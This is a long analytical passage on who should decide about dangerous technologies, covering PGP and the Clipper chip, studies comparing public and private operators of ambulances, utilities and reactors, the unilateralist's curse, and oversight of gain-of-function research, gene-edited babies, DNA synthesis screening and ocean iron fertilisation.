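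In 1991 a bill in the US Senate included a statement that communications companies should make sure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, feared that a ban on strong encryption would follow. That June he finished an encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and gave it away. Friends posted copies online, and within days people outside the United States had it.

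PGP generates a random key for each message, scrambles the message with it, and locks that key with the recipient's public key. The strength of the scrambling depends partly on the number of possible keys, which doubles with every extra bit. American companies could generally export software with 40-bit keys, which gives about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message in eight days using spare time on his institute's computers. From 1992 PGP used 128-bit keys, and searching all of those would take about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as long as searching all 40-bit keys.

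Zimmermann released the program without submitting it to outside review. Cryptographers soon showed that the encryption method he had designed for the first version was weak, and he replaced it the next year. People who had trusted the first version with dangerous secrets had been less safe than they thought.

American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. The Customs Service began to investigate Zimmermann in 1993. To convict him, prosecutors would have had to show that he had exported the software by giving it to friends in the United States. They closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. MIT Press had meanwhile published the whole program as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy and scan it into a computer.

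### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. Its 80-bit keys were far stronger than the 40 bits that companies could export, but the government would be able to listen:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own key, split the key in two and deposited the halves with two government agencies.
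2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that contained the chip's serial number and a locked copy of the key for that call.
3. Police with a wiretap order read the serial number and asked both agencies for their halves.
4. They joined the halves, unlocked the key for the call and listened.

Use of the chip was voluntary. The administration hoped that large government orders would make it the standard.

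Clipper failed for both technical and commercial reasons. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check on the block of data was only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted a false one, which would take about 65,000 attempts and less than an hour. The user could then make calls that the police could not unlock. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not properly test its strength. Foreign customers had no reason to buy telephones whose keys the American government held. Few people outside the government bought the devices, and by 1996 the administration had given up on the chip.

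Customers rejected the Clipper chip through what Mulgan calls "exit", without a vote or a court ruling. They could do so only because the administration had made the chip voluntary and alternatives such as PGP already existed.

### Code in court

Programmers also challenged the export rules in court. They argued that source code, the text of a program, is speech, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from requiring a licence to publish it. The results of three cases were mixed.

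- **Karn.** The State Department let Phil Karn export a textbook that contained encryption code but refused him permission to export a disk with the same code. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 1996.
- **Bernstein.** Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. A federal appeals court ruled for him by two to one in 1999, but then withdrew the ruling to hear the case again.
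- **Junger.** Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption code on his course website. Another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back to a lower court.

The Supreme Court never settled the question, and the government changed the rules before a ruling could require it to. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. It also allowed programmers to post free source code online if they notified the government.

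Software companies had lobbied hard for looser export rules on encryption because foreign rivals were free to sell stronger products. Online shopping also needed good encryption. Zimmermann had made the old rules look futile, but the firms probably had more influence on the timing of the change.

### The state's case and the programmers' case

The government argued that encryption would put criminals and foreign enemies beyond the reach of lawful searches. American judges approved about a thousand wiretaps a year, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation said it relied on them against kidnappers, terrorists and organised crime. Elected legislators had written the wiretap law, and judges applied it case by case. Officials questioned whether a programmer should be able to cancel that arrangement for everyone. Even imperfect export controls would help them, since delaying the spread of encryption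 by a few years would keep many foreign messages readable.

The programmers replied that the state had abused its powers before, for example by bugging Martin Luther King. They thought email made mass surveillance much easier, because a computer can scan millions of messages while someone has to open each letter by hand. They also argued that criminals could already get strong encryption abroad, so restrictions would mostly weaken the security of law-abiding people, and that a store of everyone's keys would attract thieves and spies.

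Two pieces of evidence favour the programmers. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm and that the public could debate the matter adequately without classified information. The second conclusion weakened the case of officials who had asked for trust on the basis of secrets. The federal courts began counting encrypted wiretaps in the early 2000s, and until 2012 they recorded none in which encryption kept investigators from the contents. That count understates what the state lost, because it leaves out foreign intelligence and files on seized computers.

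Even if the programmers were right about encryption, there is still the objection that they lacked the authority to decide. Zimmermann used his own judgement to decide for billions of people, and although his motives were good, he was not accountable to any of those people.

### A pause and a release

| Question | Recombinant DNA | PGP |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Leading biologists, then the NIH for the work it funded; companies for their own work | Zimmermann, with friends who posted the program |
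| Who outside could find out? | Journalists at Asilomar and readers of the NIH's rules; trade secrets hid some company work | Anyone, once he had released it, because he published the code |
| Who outside could stop it? | The NIH, by withdrawing grants; the Cambridge council within its city; no federal safety regulator for most private research | Nobody after the release; prosecutors could only punish him |
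| Who paid for harm? | Untested, as the research has caused no known outbreak; victims would have had to prove which laboratory infected them | Victims of crimes that police could not solve without the encrypted evidence; Zimmermann owed them nothing |

The biologists' restraint worked partly because the field was small, its members knew one another, and most of them depended on the same few funders and journals. Someone who ignored the moratorium might have had trouble publishing the result or winning the next grant. Public money therefore strengthened the profession's self-governance even before the NIH had rules to enforce. The pressure from funders would weaken as private and individual work in biology grew.

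Zimmermann needed no laboratory, grant or journal. The government was also less credible as a neutral judge of encryption than the NIH was of laboratory safety, because the NSA wanted to read the messages the software protected. If the government had proposed a moratorium, many programmers would have ignored it.

The biologists could also correct a mistake more easily than Zimmermann could. They lost some time by choosing to wait, but the NIH loosened the rules when the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared. If PGP had done more harm than good, neither Zimmermann nor the government could have withdrawn it.

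## 1990 to 2016: measured comparisons of public and private operators

To judge whether states or companies handle danger more responsibly, economists and political scientists have compared large numbers of public and private operators that do similar work, such as running power plants, water supplies and ambulances. Single disasters such as Chernobyl and Fukushima are a poor guide because they differ in too many other ways. Neither kind of operator does better in every comparison, but the results fit a fairly simple theory about what each has reason to neglect.

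### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to run it. They argued that the choice would not matter if a contract could specify everything the government wanted, because the government could demand the same results from an employee as from a contractor. But real contracts are incomplete. A prison contract cannot list every decision that will affect safety, and whoever controls the building makes the decisions the contract leaves out. Economists call this power "residual control rights". Hart and colleagues note that regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, so the theory also applies to a licensed firm.

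Suppose a prison manager could save 10 by hiring cheaper guards, and that this would do 15 worth of harm to prisoners and the public. Everyone involved can see the harm, but nobody can prove it in court. A private owner does not need permission, so he makes the cut, keeps the 10 and leaves the harm to others. A public manager needs the government's approval. The government counts the harm as well as the saving and refuses, so she gains nothing by proposing the cut. (Hart and colleagues' formal results assume that a cut never does more harm than it saves, but they say the opposite case is easy to analyse.)

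Now suppose the manager could also make the prison more secure, which is worth 12 to society and costs him 4 in effort. The private owner cannot charge for the improvement without a new agreement, so he bargains with the government. In the model they split the 12 equally. He makes the improvement because the 6 he gets is more than the 4 it costs him.

The public manager is in a weaker position because the government can replace her and still use part of her idea. If the government can get half the benefit without her, she can bargain only over the other 6, of which she receives 3. That is less than the effort would cost her, so she does not make the improvement.

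In this example the private owner's harmful cut makes society 5 worse off and his improvement makes it 8 better off, for a net gain of 3. The public manager changes nothing, so private ownership is better despite the harmful cut. If the cut did 20 worth of harm instead of 15, private ownership would leave society 2 worse off, and public ownership would be better. Public ownership would also be better with the original numbers if the manager were harder to replace, because she would then make the improvement but still not the cut.

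In the general version, the manager puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The first saves c(*e*) and does harm b(*e*), and the second adds β(*i*) to quality. What each party maximises is different:

- **Society:** c(*e*) − b(*e*) + β(*i*) − *e* − *i*
- **Private owner:** c(*e*) + ½β(*i*) − *e* − *i*
- **Public manager:** ½λ[c(*e*) − b(*e*) + β(*i*)] − *e* − *i*

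Here λ is the share of the benefit that the government cannot get without the manager, which was one half in the example. The private owner's payoff does not include the harm b(*e*), so he cuts costs too much. He also does too little to improve quality, because he receives only half the gain. The public manager does too little to cut costs and too little to improve quality. Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower.

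Public ownership does better where cutting costs can do a lot of harm that nobody can specify in advance or prove afterwards, provided that there is little left to invent or that public employees have good reason to invent it. Private ownership does better where new ideas matter and the harm from cutting costs is small or easy to verify. A factory whose emissions can be metered is a better candidate for private ownership than a laboratory whose safety depends on habits that no inspector sees. Competition strengthens the case for private ownership if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, but the people a dangerous technology puts at risk are often not its customers.

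The case for public ownership also depends on the official who approves or refuses cost cuts. In the basic model, that official represents the rest of society, but the officials who chose not to test milk near the Nevada test site did not. Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who privatise too little because they reward supporters with public jobs, and corrupt politicians who privatise too much because a company will pay a larger bribe for a prison than a warden will pay for his job.

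### Ambulances in Stockholm

Deaths are easier to measure than prison quality. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, tested the theory on ambulances in Stockholm County between 2009 and 2016. Private firms won five-year contracts at auction and worked alongside a public provider. Dispatchers normally sent the nearest ambulance, whoever owned it, so patients could not choose a provider and firms could not pick the easier patients. The researchers also compared callers only with others from the same area of about 190 by 140 metres. Whether these callers got a public or a private crew depended mostly on which vehicle was free and close by.

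The county could fine a firm whose crews set off too slowly, and it monitored how long they took to arrive. Private crews were 8 percent faster than public ones to respond to a call and 7 percent faster to reach the patient. But no fine depended on whether patients survived. About 31 percent of patients died within three years, and the risk was 0.42 percentage points higher for those who got a private ambulance, a relative increase of 1.4 percent. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that this amounted to roughly 420 additional deaths for each year of the contracts.

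Poorer diagnosis seems to be part of the explanation. Private crews judged their patients to be less ill and left 32 percent more of them at home. They had no financial reason to do so, because the county paid a fixed sum however many patients they carried. For cardiac arrest, which is hard to misdiagnose, public and private crews did equally well. Knutsson and Tyrefors think the private firms saved money on staff. The firms' employees worked longer hours and had less training on the job, and the firms relied more on temporary workers, although some differences between the two workforces are statistically uncertain. By a conservative estimate, the lost years of healthy life were worth a quarter of the total cost of the county's ambulance service, considerably more than outsourcing saved.

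This is close to what Hart and colleagues' theory implies, with good results on what the contract specified and worse ones on what it left out. Other studies of health care are more favourable to private firms. *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) examined Swedish elderly care between 1990 and 2009, and Knutsson and Tyrefors cite it as finding lower mortality in private nursing homes than in public ones. The results may differ because people can often choose their nursing home but not their ambulance.

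Another reply is that the county wrote a poor contract. If a stricter contract could have protected patients, the fault lay with the county as much as with private ownership. Tyrefors now leads a project on this question, described in IFN's *Procure Better*. The project examines what happened when Stockholm changed its requirements for ambulance firms.

### Power plants, hospitals and water

In the United States, federal laws on clean air and safe drinking water apply to both public and private operators. *When Governments Regulate Governments*, by Konisky and Teodoro, compared how well the two groups complied. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

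Konisky and Teodoro chose types of facility that do much the same work under public or private ownership. They then adjusted statistically for other differences, rather than pairing each public facility with a similar private one. For air pollution, these differences included the facility's size, past inspections and violations, the state, the year, and local income and unemployment. For water, they also included whether a utility used groundwater or rivers and lakes, which are easier to pollute.

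| Outcome | Average | Public operators, compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule in a given year | 11% of facilities | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violation in a given year | 5% of facilities | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations of water rules | 0.15 per utility a year | About 14% more | Yes |
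| Failures to test water or report results | 0.69 per utility a year | About 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | – | Almost no difference | No |
| A fine after an air violation | – | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | – | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The gaps in air violations look larger in relative than in absolute terms. A public power plant or hospital was only about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be in violation in a given year. The figures on testing and reporting are perhaps the best evidence about management, because a utility can exceed a health limit when its river is dirty, but failing to take samples is mostly its managers' fault.

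Konisky and Teodoro assume that an operator obeys a rule when it expects to lose less by obeying than by breaking it. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Regulators also find it harder to punish a fellow government. A fine on a public utility takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and closing the utility may be impossible. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

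Public agencies also have allies who can change the rules for them. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost a series of court decisions because its Tellico Dam violated the Endangered Species Act, but Congress then exempted the dam. Even after the raid on Rocky Flats, prosecutors refused to charge Energy Department officials.

The evidence that public operators break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that they escape punishment. Only one of the three gaps in enforcement was larger than chance could easily explain. Konisky and Teodoro still count the gap in formal action on water as evidence because their data cover nearly every large utility. This is too generous, because even with complete records, chance affects which utilities break a rule in a given year and which of those the regulator pursues. The study also doesn't directly test whether lighter punishment led to more violations.

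Ownership may not have caused the whole difference in violations. Governments often end up running the services that companies do not want, and no statistical adjustment can fully account for how hard those services are to run. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that has to report under the clean-air law, the differences between public and private owners were no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that its figures show several differences.

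On the other hand, auditors found in 2011 that states were not reporting all water violations to the federal government. If state officials enforce the rules less strictly against public utilities, the true gap is larger than the reported one. On balance, the study makes it hard to argue that public ownership leads to better compliance with ordinary safety rules, but it does not show that a company would have run the same facilities better.

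### American reactors change hands

Nuclear reactors can threaten a whole region, which water utilities and hospitals rarely do. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) describes how regulated utilities, most with only one or two reactors, ran the US nuclear industry for four decades. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and from the late 1990s the utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put "possible cost-cutting initiatives" first in a list of operational safety issues that industry consolidation might raise.

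The sellers were investor-owned utilities (Karney 2019, *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*), so these sales were not privatisations. They test the effect of giving a private owner more to gain from profit, rather than the effect of a state handing over to a company.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at reactors that utilities kept. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected the whole industry, such as better equipment or stricter inspection. The measures were unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, but the estimates are imprecise because such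 events are rare.

The result is more impressive because the new owners also ran their reactors for more hours, which should have created more opportunities for something to go wrong. In a summary of her research, Hausman (2014) cites Davis and Wolfram's finding that output rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total.

She suggests that profit explains both changes. For example, a reactor might earn $1 million a day above its running costs, and a $5 million repair might remove a 10 percent chance of a 100-day shutdown. The shutdown would cost the owner $100 million, so removing the risk is worth $10 million, more than the repair costs. Price regulation had let utilities pass some of the cost of breakdowns on to their customers. A utility that could recover three quarters of the loss this way would gain only $2.5 million from the same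 repair, and might put it off.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, later repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales did not visibly make the reactors less safe, as critics had feared they would, but it is less certain that the sales made the reactors safer.

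According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, American researchers also found no widespread safety lapses after the deregulation of US aviation, US railways and British nuclear power. But they warned that staff cuts and financial pressure could damage safety, especially while companies were adjusting.

### From small violations to catastrophes

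Meltdowns are too rare for a comparison of this kind to measure their risk. Suppose that 50 reactors change hands and each then runs for 15 years without a meltdown, for a total of 750 reactor-years. When an event has not occurred, a statistical rule of thumb puts its highest plausible risk at about three divided by the number of trials. The risk of a meltdown could therefore be as high as 1 in 250 per reactor each year, far more than any regulator would knowingly accept.

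It would also be hard to tell a safe group of owners from a dangerous one. If each sold reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown per year, ten times the risk at the others, there would still be a 47 percent chance that none of the 50 sold reactors melted down during the 15 years.

Researchers have to study smaller failures instead and assume that these are correlated with the risk of a large one. Hausman acknowledges that her study relies on this assumption. It is reasonable for some accidents. The meltdown at Three Mile Island, for example, followed a harmless failure of the same kind at another plant, so an owner who took small faults seriously might have prevented it.

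Reliable operation does not show that a plant is safe from dangers that ordinary operation never tests. TEPCO built Fukushima Daiichi on ground too low to escape the 2011 tsunami, and a perfect record of working pumps and punctual reports would not have changed that. The profit motive is also weaker for such dangers. A breakdown costs the owner money straight away, but much of the cost of a catastrophe falls on other people, because the owner cannot pay damages beyond its assets (the judgment-proof problem). An owner who pays for a repair to avoid a 100-day shutdown may therefore still refuse to pay for a sea wall that will probably never be needed. The owner has even less reason to pay if the plant is due to close soon, and Hausman makes the same point about ordinary repairs.

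Counts of small failures also depend on honest reporting. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers more likely to follow reporting rules, but did not change how much care they took over safety. A closely monitored plant may therefore look worse than a less closely monitored one that is no safer.

Counts of safety events also depend on which list is used. According to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, French operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for nuclear safety, and few if any of those appear in the international database of nuclear events. An emergency shutdown is harder to conceal than a missed inspection, so Hausman's results are less affected by this problem than studies that rely on what operators choose to report.

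### Secret work and developers without a regulator

All the private operators in these studies worked under rules that somebody else could enforce. Konisky and Teodoro attribute companies' better compliance to the regulator's power to fine them or put them out of business. Their findings give no reason to trust a company that no regulator inspects, and by their reasoning such a company's advantage over a government agency should shrink or disappear. Hausman warns that her result might not hold if safety rules became weaker. The new owners feared long shutdowns partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order them.

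The comparisons also required records that outsiders could use. In Stockholm, researchers could track patients for three years after an ambulance crew had left them at home. From response times alone, they would have concluded that the private crews were better. A secret programme, whether run by a ministry or a company, can publish its favourable figures and withhold the rest. Nobody could repeat Konisky and Teodoro's study for nuclear weapons plants in the years when the Energy Department claimed exemption from hazardous waste rules, because plants that did not have to follow the rules would have no record of breaking them.

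The dangers these operators dealt with were also familiar. Regulators could set limits for contaminants in water because scientists already knew roughly what the contaminants did to people. With a new technology, nobody can say in advance which cost cuts are dangerous. A contract can then cover less of the harm, which in Hart and colleagues' theory favours public ownership. But new safety ideas are also worth more, which favours private ownership. The theory does not settle which effect is larger.

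Operators and developers also make different kinds of decisions. A water company decides how often to test its water, and a reactor's owner decides when to replace a pump, so both are choosing how carefully to run something that already exists. Truman had to decide whether to create a new danger, the hydrogen bomb. Compliance figures cannot show whether a president or a chief executive would make that kind of decision better.

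The incentives in these comparisons are more likely to apply to AI developers than the rankings of public and private operators are. Private operators respond strongly to whatever outsiders measure and penalise, so inspectors of a private developer should look hardest at what is not measured under its licence, such as staff fatigue and training. With a state developer, it matters more whether the regulator can enforce its orders. A fine may only move public money from one account to another. A state developer can less easily ignore a regulator that can refuse or suspend its licence, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can for the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors.

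Some evidence suggests that licensing itself affects safety. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that American reactors with longer licence reviews had fewer reportable safety events. This is only an association. Reviews grew longer from about 1970, so the reactors with long reviews also tended to be newer, and better designs may explain part of the difference.

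## 2005 to 2026: individuals and start-ups in biology and climate engineering

The power plants, hospitals and reactors in those comparisons all had an outside inspector. Since the mid-2000s, much of the riskiest work in biology and climate engineering has had none, or has had one only because a public agency was funding the work. The price of custom-made DNA fell from dollars to cents per letter, so small laboratories could order material that had once taken a large institute years to make. A first attempt at climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, required only a fishing boat or a weather balloon. Many more people could therefore act without anyone's permission, which is a problem even if they all mean well.

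### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each can carry out a project alone and makes an imperfect estimate of its value. If the project is harmful, most of them will probably see this and hold back, but a single actor who overestimates its value can go ahead anyway. The most optimistic actor in effect decides for everyone, so harmful projects go ahead too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

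Suppose each of *N* actors has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and so a 95 percent chance of holding back. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95<sup>*N*</sup>, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Number of actors | Chance that all hold back | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
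| 10 | about 60% | about 40% |
| 50 | about 8% | about 92% |

Each of the fifty actors is as careful as the single actor. However, the result depends on the actors making their mistakes independently. If all fifty relied on the same flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 5 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

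- **Talk first.** The actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if they cannot identify one another, if the information is itself dangerous, or if they still disagree afterwards.
- **Discount your own optimism.** An actor's decision only makes a difference if everyone else has held back, so she should ask what the project is probably worth given that nobody else likes it. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. With four actors, each should wait for an estimate a full standard deviation above zero.
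- **Defer to the group.** The actors follow existing laws or hold a majority vote, even if they privately disagree with the result. In the example with ten actors, the chance that six or more make the same mistake independently is less than 3 in a million.

Deferring to national law does not help if countries disagree, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues also leave open who should vote. Limiting the vote to people able to carry out the project excludes the much larger number of people it might harm, as well as anyone who never acquired the means because they thought the project was such a bad idea.

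Deference can also block good acts, an objection Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret official history of the Vietnam War in 1971. Most of his colleagues with access to it presumably thought that leaking it was wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle, an admission that the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises. But they suggest that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg.

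The curse also applies to vetoes. If fifty bodies could each block a useful experiment, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would block it would be 92 percent.

The objection is stronger for leaks than for microbes. Ellsberg's colleagues had careers to protect, which made them poor judges of whether the public should see the Pentagon Papers. An engineered virus, however, can spread to people who had no part in the decision and might have no treatment for it.

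### Bird flu and horsepox

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The US National Institutes of Health paid for both projects, hoping to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for.

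Most outsiders could object only when the teams wanted to publish. In December 2011 an advisory board to the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work, though it could not order them to. The next month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, later extended to a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his final version abroad, then granted it. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

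The researchers showed some restraint, but only after they had created the viruses. Stronger limits came from the US government, which had paid for the work. It stopped funding certain such experiments in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with case-by-case review. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties that could seriously harm society. The forbidden results include making an agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

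Some microbiologists think the ban will also stop useful work on vaccines and outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who wanted tighter controls, said agencies could interpret the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

In 2017 the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that University of Alberta researchers led by David Evans had recreated the horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. Tonix funded the work, which did not depend on a government grant. Horsepox is probably extinct in nature and is not known to be dangerous to people, and Tonix wanted to use it as a safer smallpox vaccine. But it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it. Critics said that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, and that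 safer vaccines already existed.

Tonix and Evans's team decided to go ahead, and no outside body had to judge whether the benefit justified the risk. Evans told a World Health Organization advisory committee about the work in 2016, after the virus had been made. The journal *PLOS ONE* published the method in January 2018, after two other journals had rejected the paper.

The July 2026 ban would not have applied to a privately funded Canadian project. The policy only commits a working group to exploring limits on privately funded research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The gap is long-standing. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, and that the only safety law with real penalties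 applies to specific listed agents and toxins.

### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection. The edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and the girls may pass any unintended effects on to their own children.

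Many laboratories had the tools to create gene-edited babies. An international summit of scientists had called it irresponsible in 2015, and Chinese guidelines forbade it but carried no serious penalty. He Jiankui went ahead anyway, with a forged ethics approval. Several American scientists knew of his plans and some urged him to stop, but none of them warned the public. His case fits the unilateralist's curse in that one person acted when many could have. It fits less well with the theory's assumption of good motives, because he also hoped for fame.

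In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues and confirmed that a third edited baby had been born. Since March 2021, implanting edited human embryos has been a specific crime in China. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research on gene editing. The punishment may deter others, but it came after the birth of three children who had no say in the experiment and bear its risks.

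The scientists who worked on "mirror" bacteria warned of the danger much earlier. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A bacterium made from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should build one unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe, and they asked funders not to support such work. Several of them had been working towards mirror cells, partly with public grants.

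They estimated that nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least ten years. This made restraint easier than it was for the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974, since no one had to abandon an experiment that was ready to run. It also gave them time to settle the matter among themselves before any maverick had the means to ignore them. Their request is not binding, but in federally funded American laboratories the 2026 policy may now have much the same effect as a binding one, because it applies to any biological agent and lists the disruption of useful immune responses among the forbidden results.

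### Who checks orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse a dangerous request before anyone starts an experiment. Private companies and researchers took the first steps towards screening after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, recount. A careful supplier handles an order as follows:

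1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use.
3. The supplier fills, delays or refuses the order.

Screening would probably not have stopped the horsepox project, because it is meant to let through customers such as a university laboratory with a stated medical purpose. It mainly keeps dangerous sequences from people who cannot explain why they want them.

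Many large DNA suppliers follow a shared screening protocol, but Jason Gammack, whose company makes DNA, calls this "largely an honor system" (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that screens. Screening against databases of known threats is also less reliable for new designs.

The US government first required DNA screening as a condition of its grants: under a 2024 framework, researchers with federal life-sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

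Federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA and DNA-printing machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every customer and screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation. New machines must block any job the software has not approved. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

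The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) cites an estimate that the federal government funds 75 percent of American life-sciences research. But a supplier may still sell to a privately funded laboratory or an individual without screening the order.

Biologists have pointed out other gaps, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the length limit leaves a loophole, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about printing machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for its new duties. Esvelt and Endy still consider the policy an improvement.

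Only Congress can extend the screening duty to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require screening. In June, DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for such a law (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The manufacturers would benefit commercially, since less careful rivals would have to bear the same costs. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, supports binding rules but warns that the industry could capture its regulator.

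An American law would also leave out many suppliers abroad. China has about 34 percent of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins thinks that conditions for selling to American customers could spread screening without a treaty, but that would work only for suppliers that want American business.

### Iron in the Pacific

In July 2012 a fishing boat scattered about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific, west of the Haida Gwaii islands in Canada. Russ George, an American businessman, had promoted the plan. Iron makes plankton grow, and the plankton take up carbon dioxide. George hoped that some of this carbon would sink, so that the project could sell carbon credits. He also hoped that the plankton would feed salmon.

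Old Massett, an Indigenous village on the islands, lent about 2.5 million Canadian dollars after its residents voted for the project. The scheme therefore had more local consent than most of the ventures described here. But it affected water that other people and countries also used, and scientists warned that the iron could cause toxic blooms or deplete the water's oxygen. Most outsiders learned of the release from a newspaper three months later.

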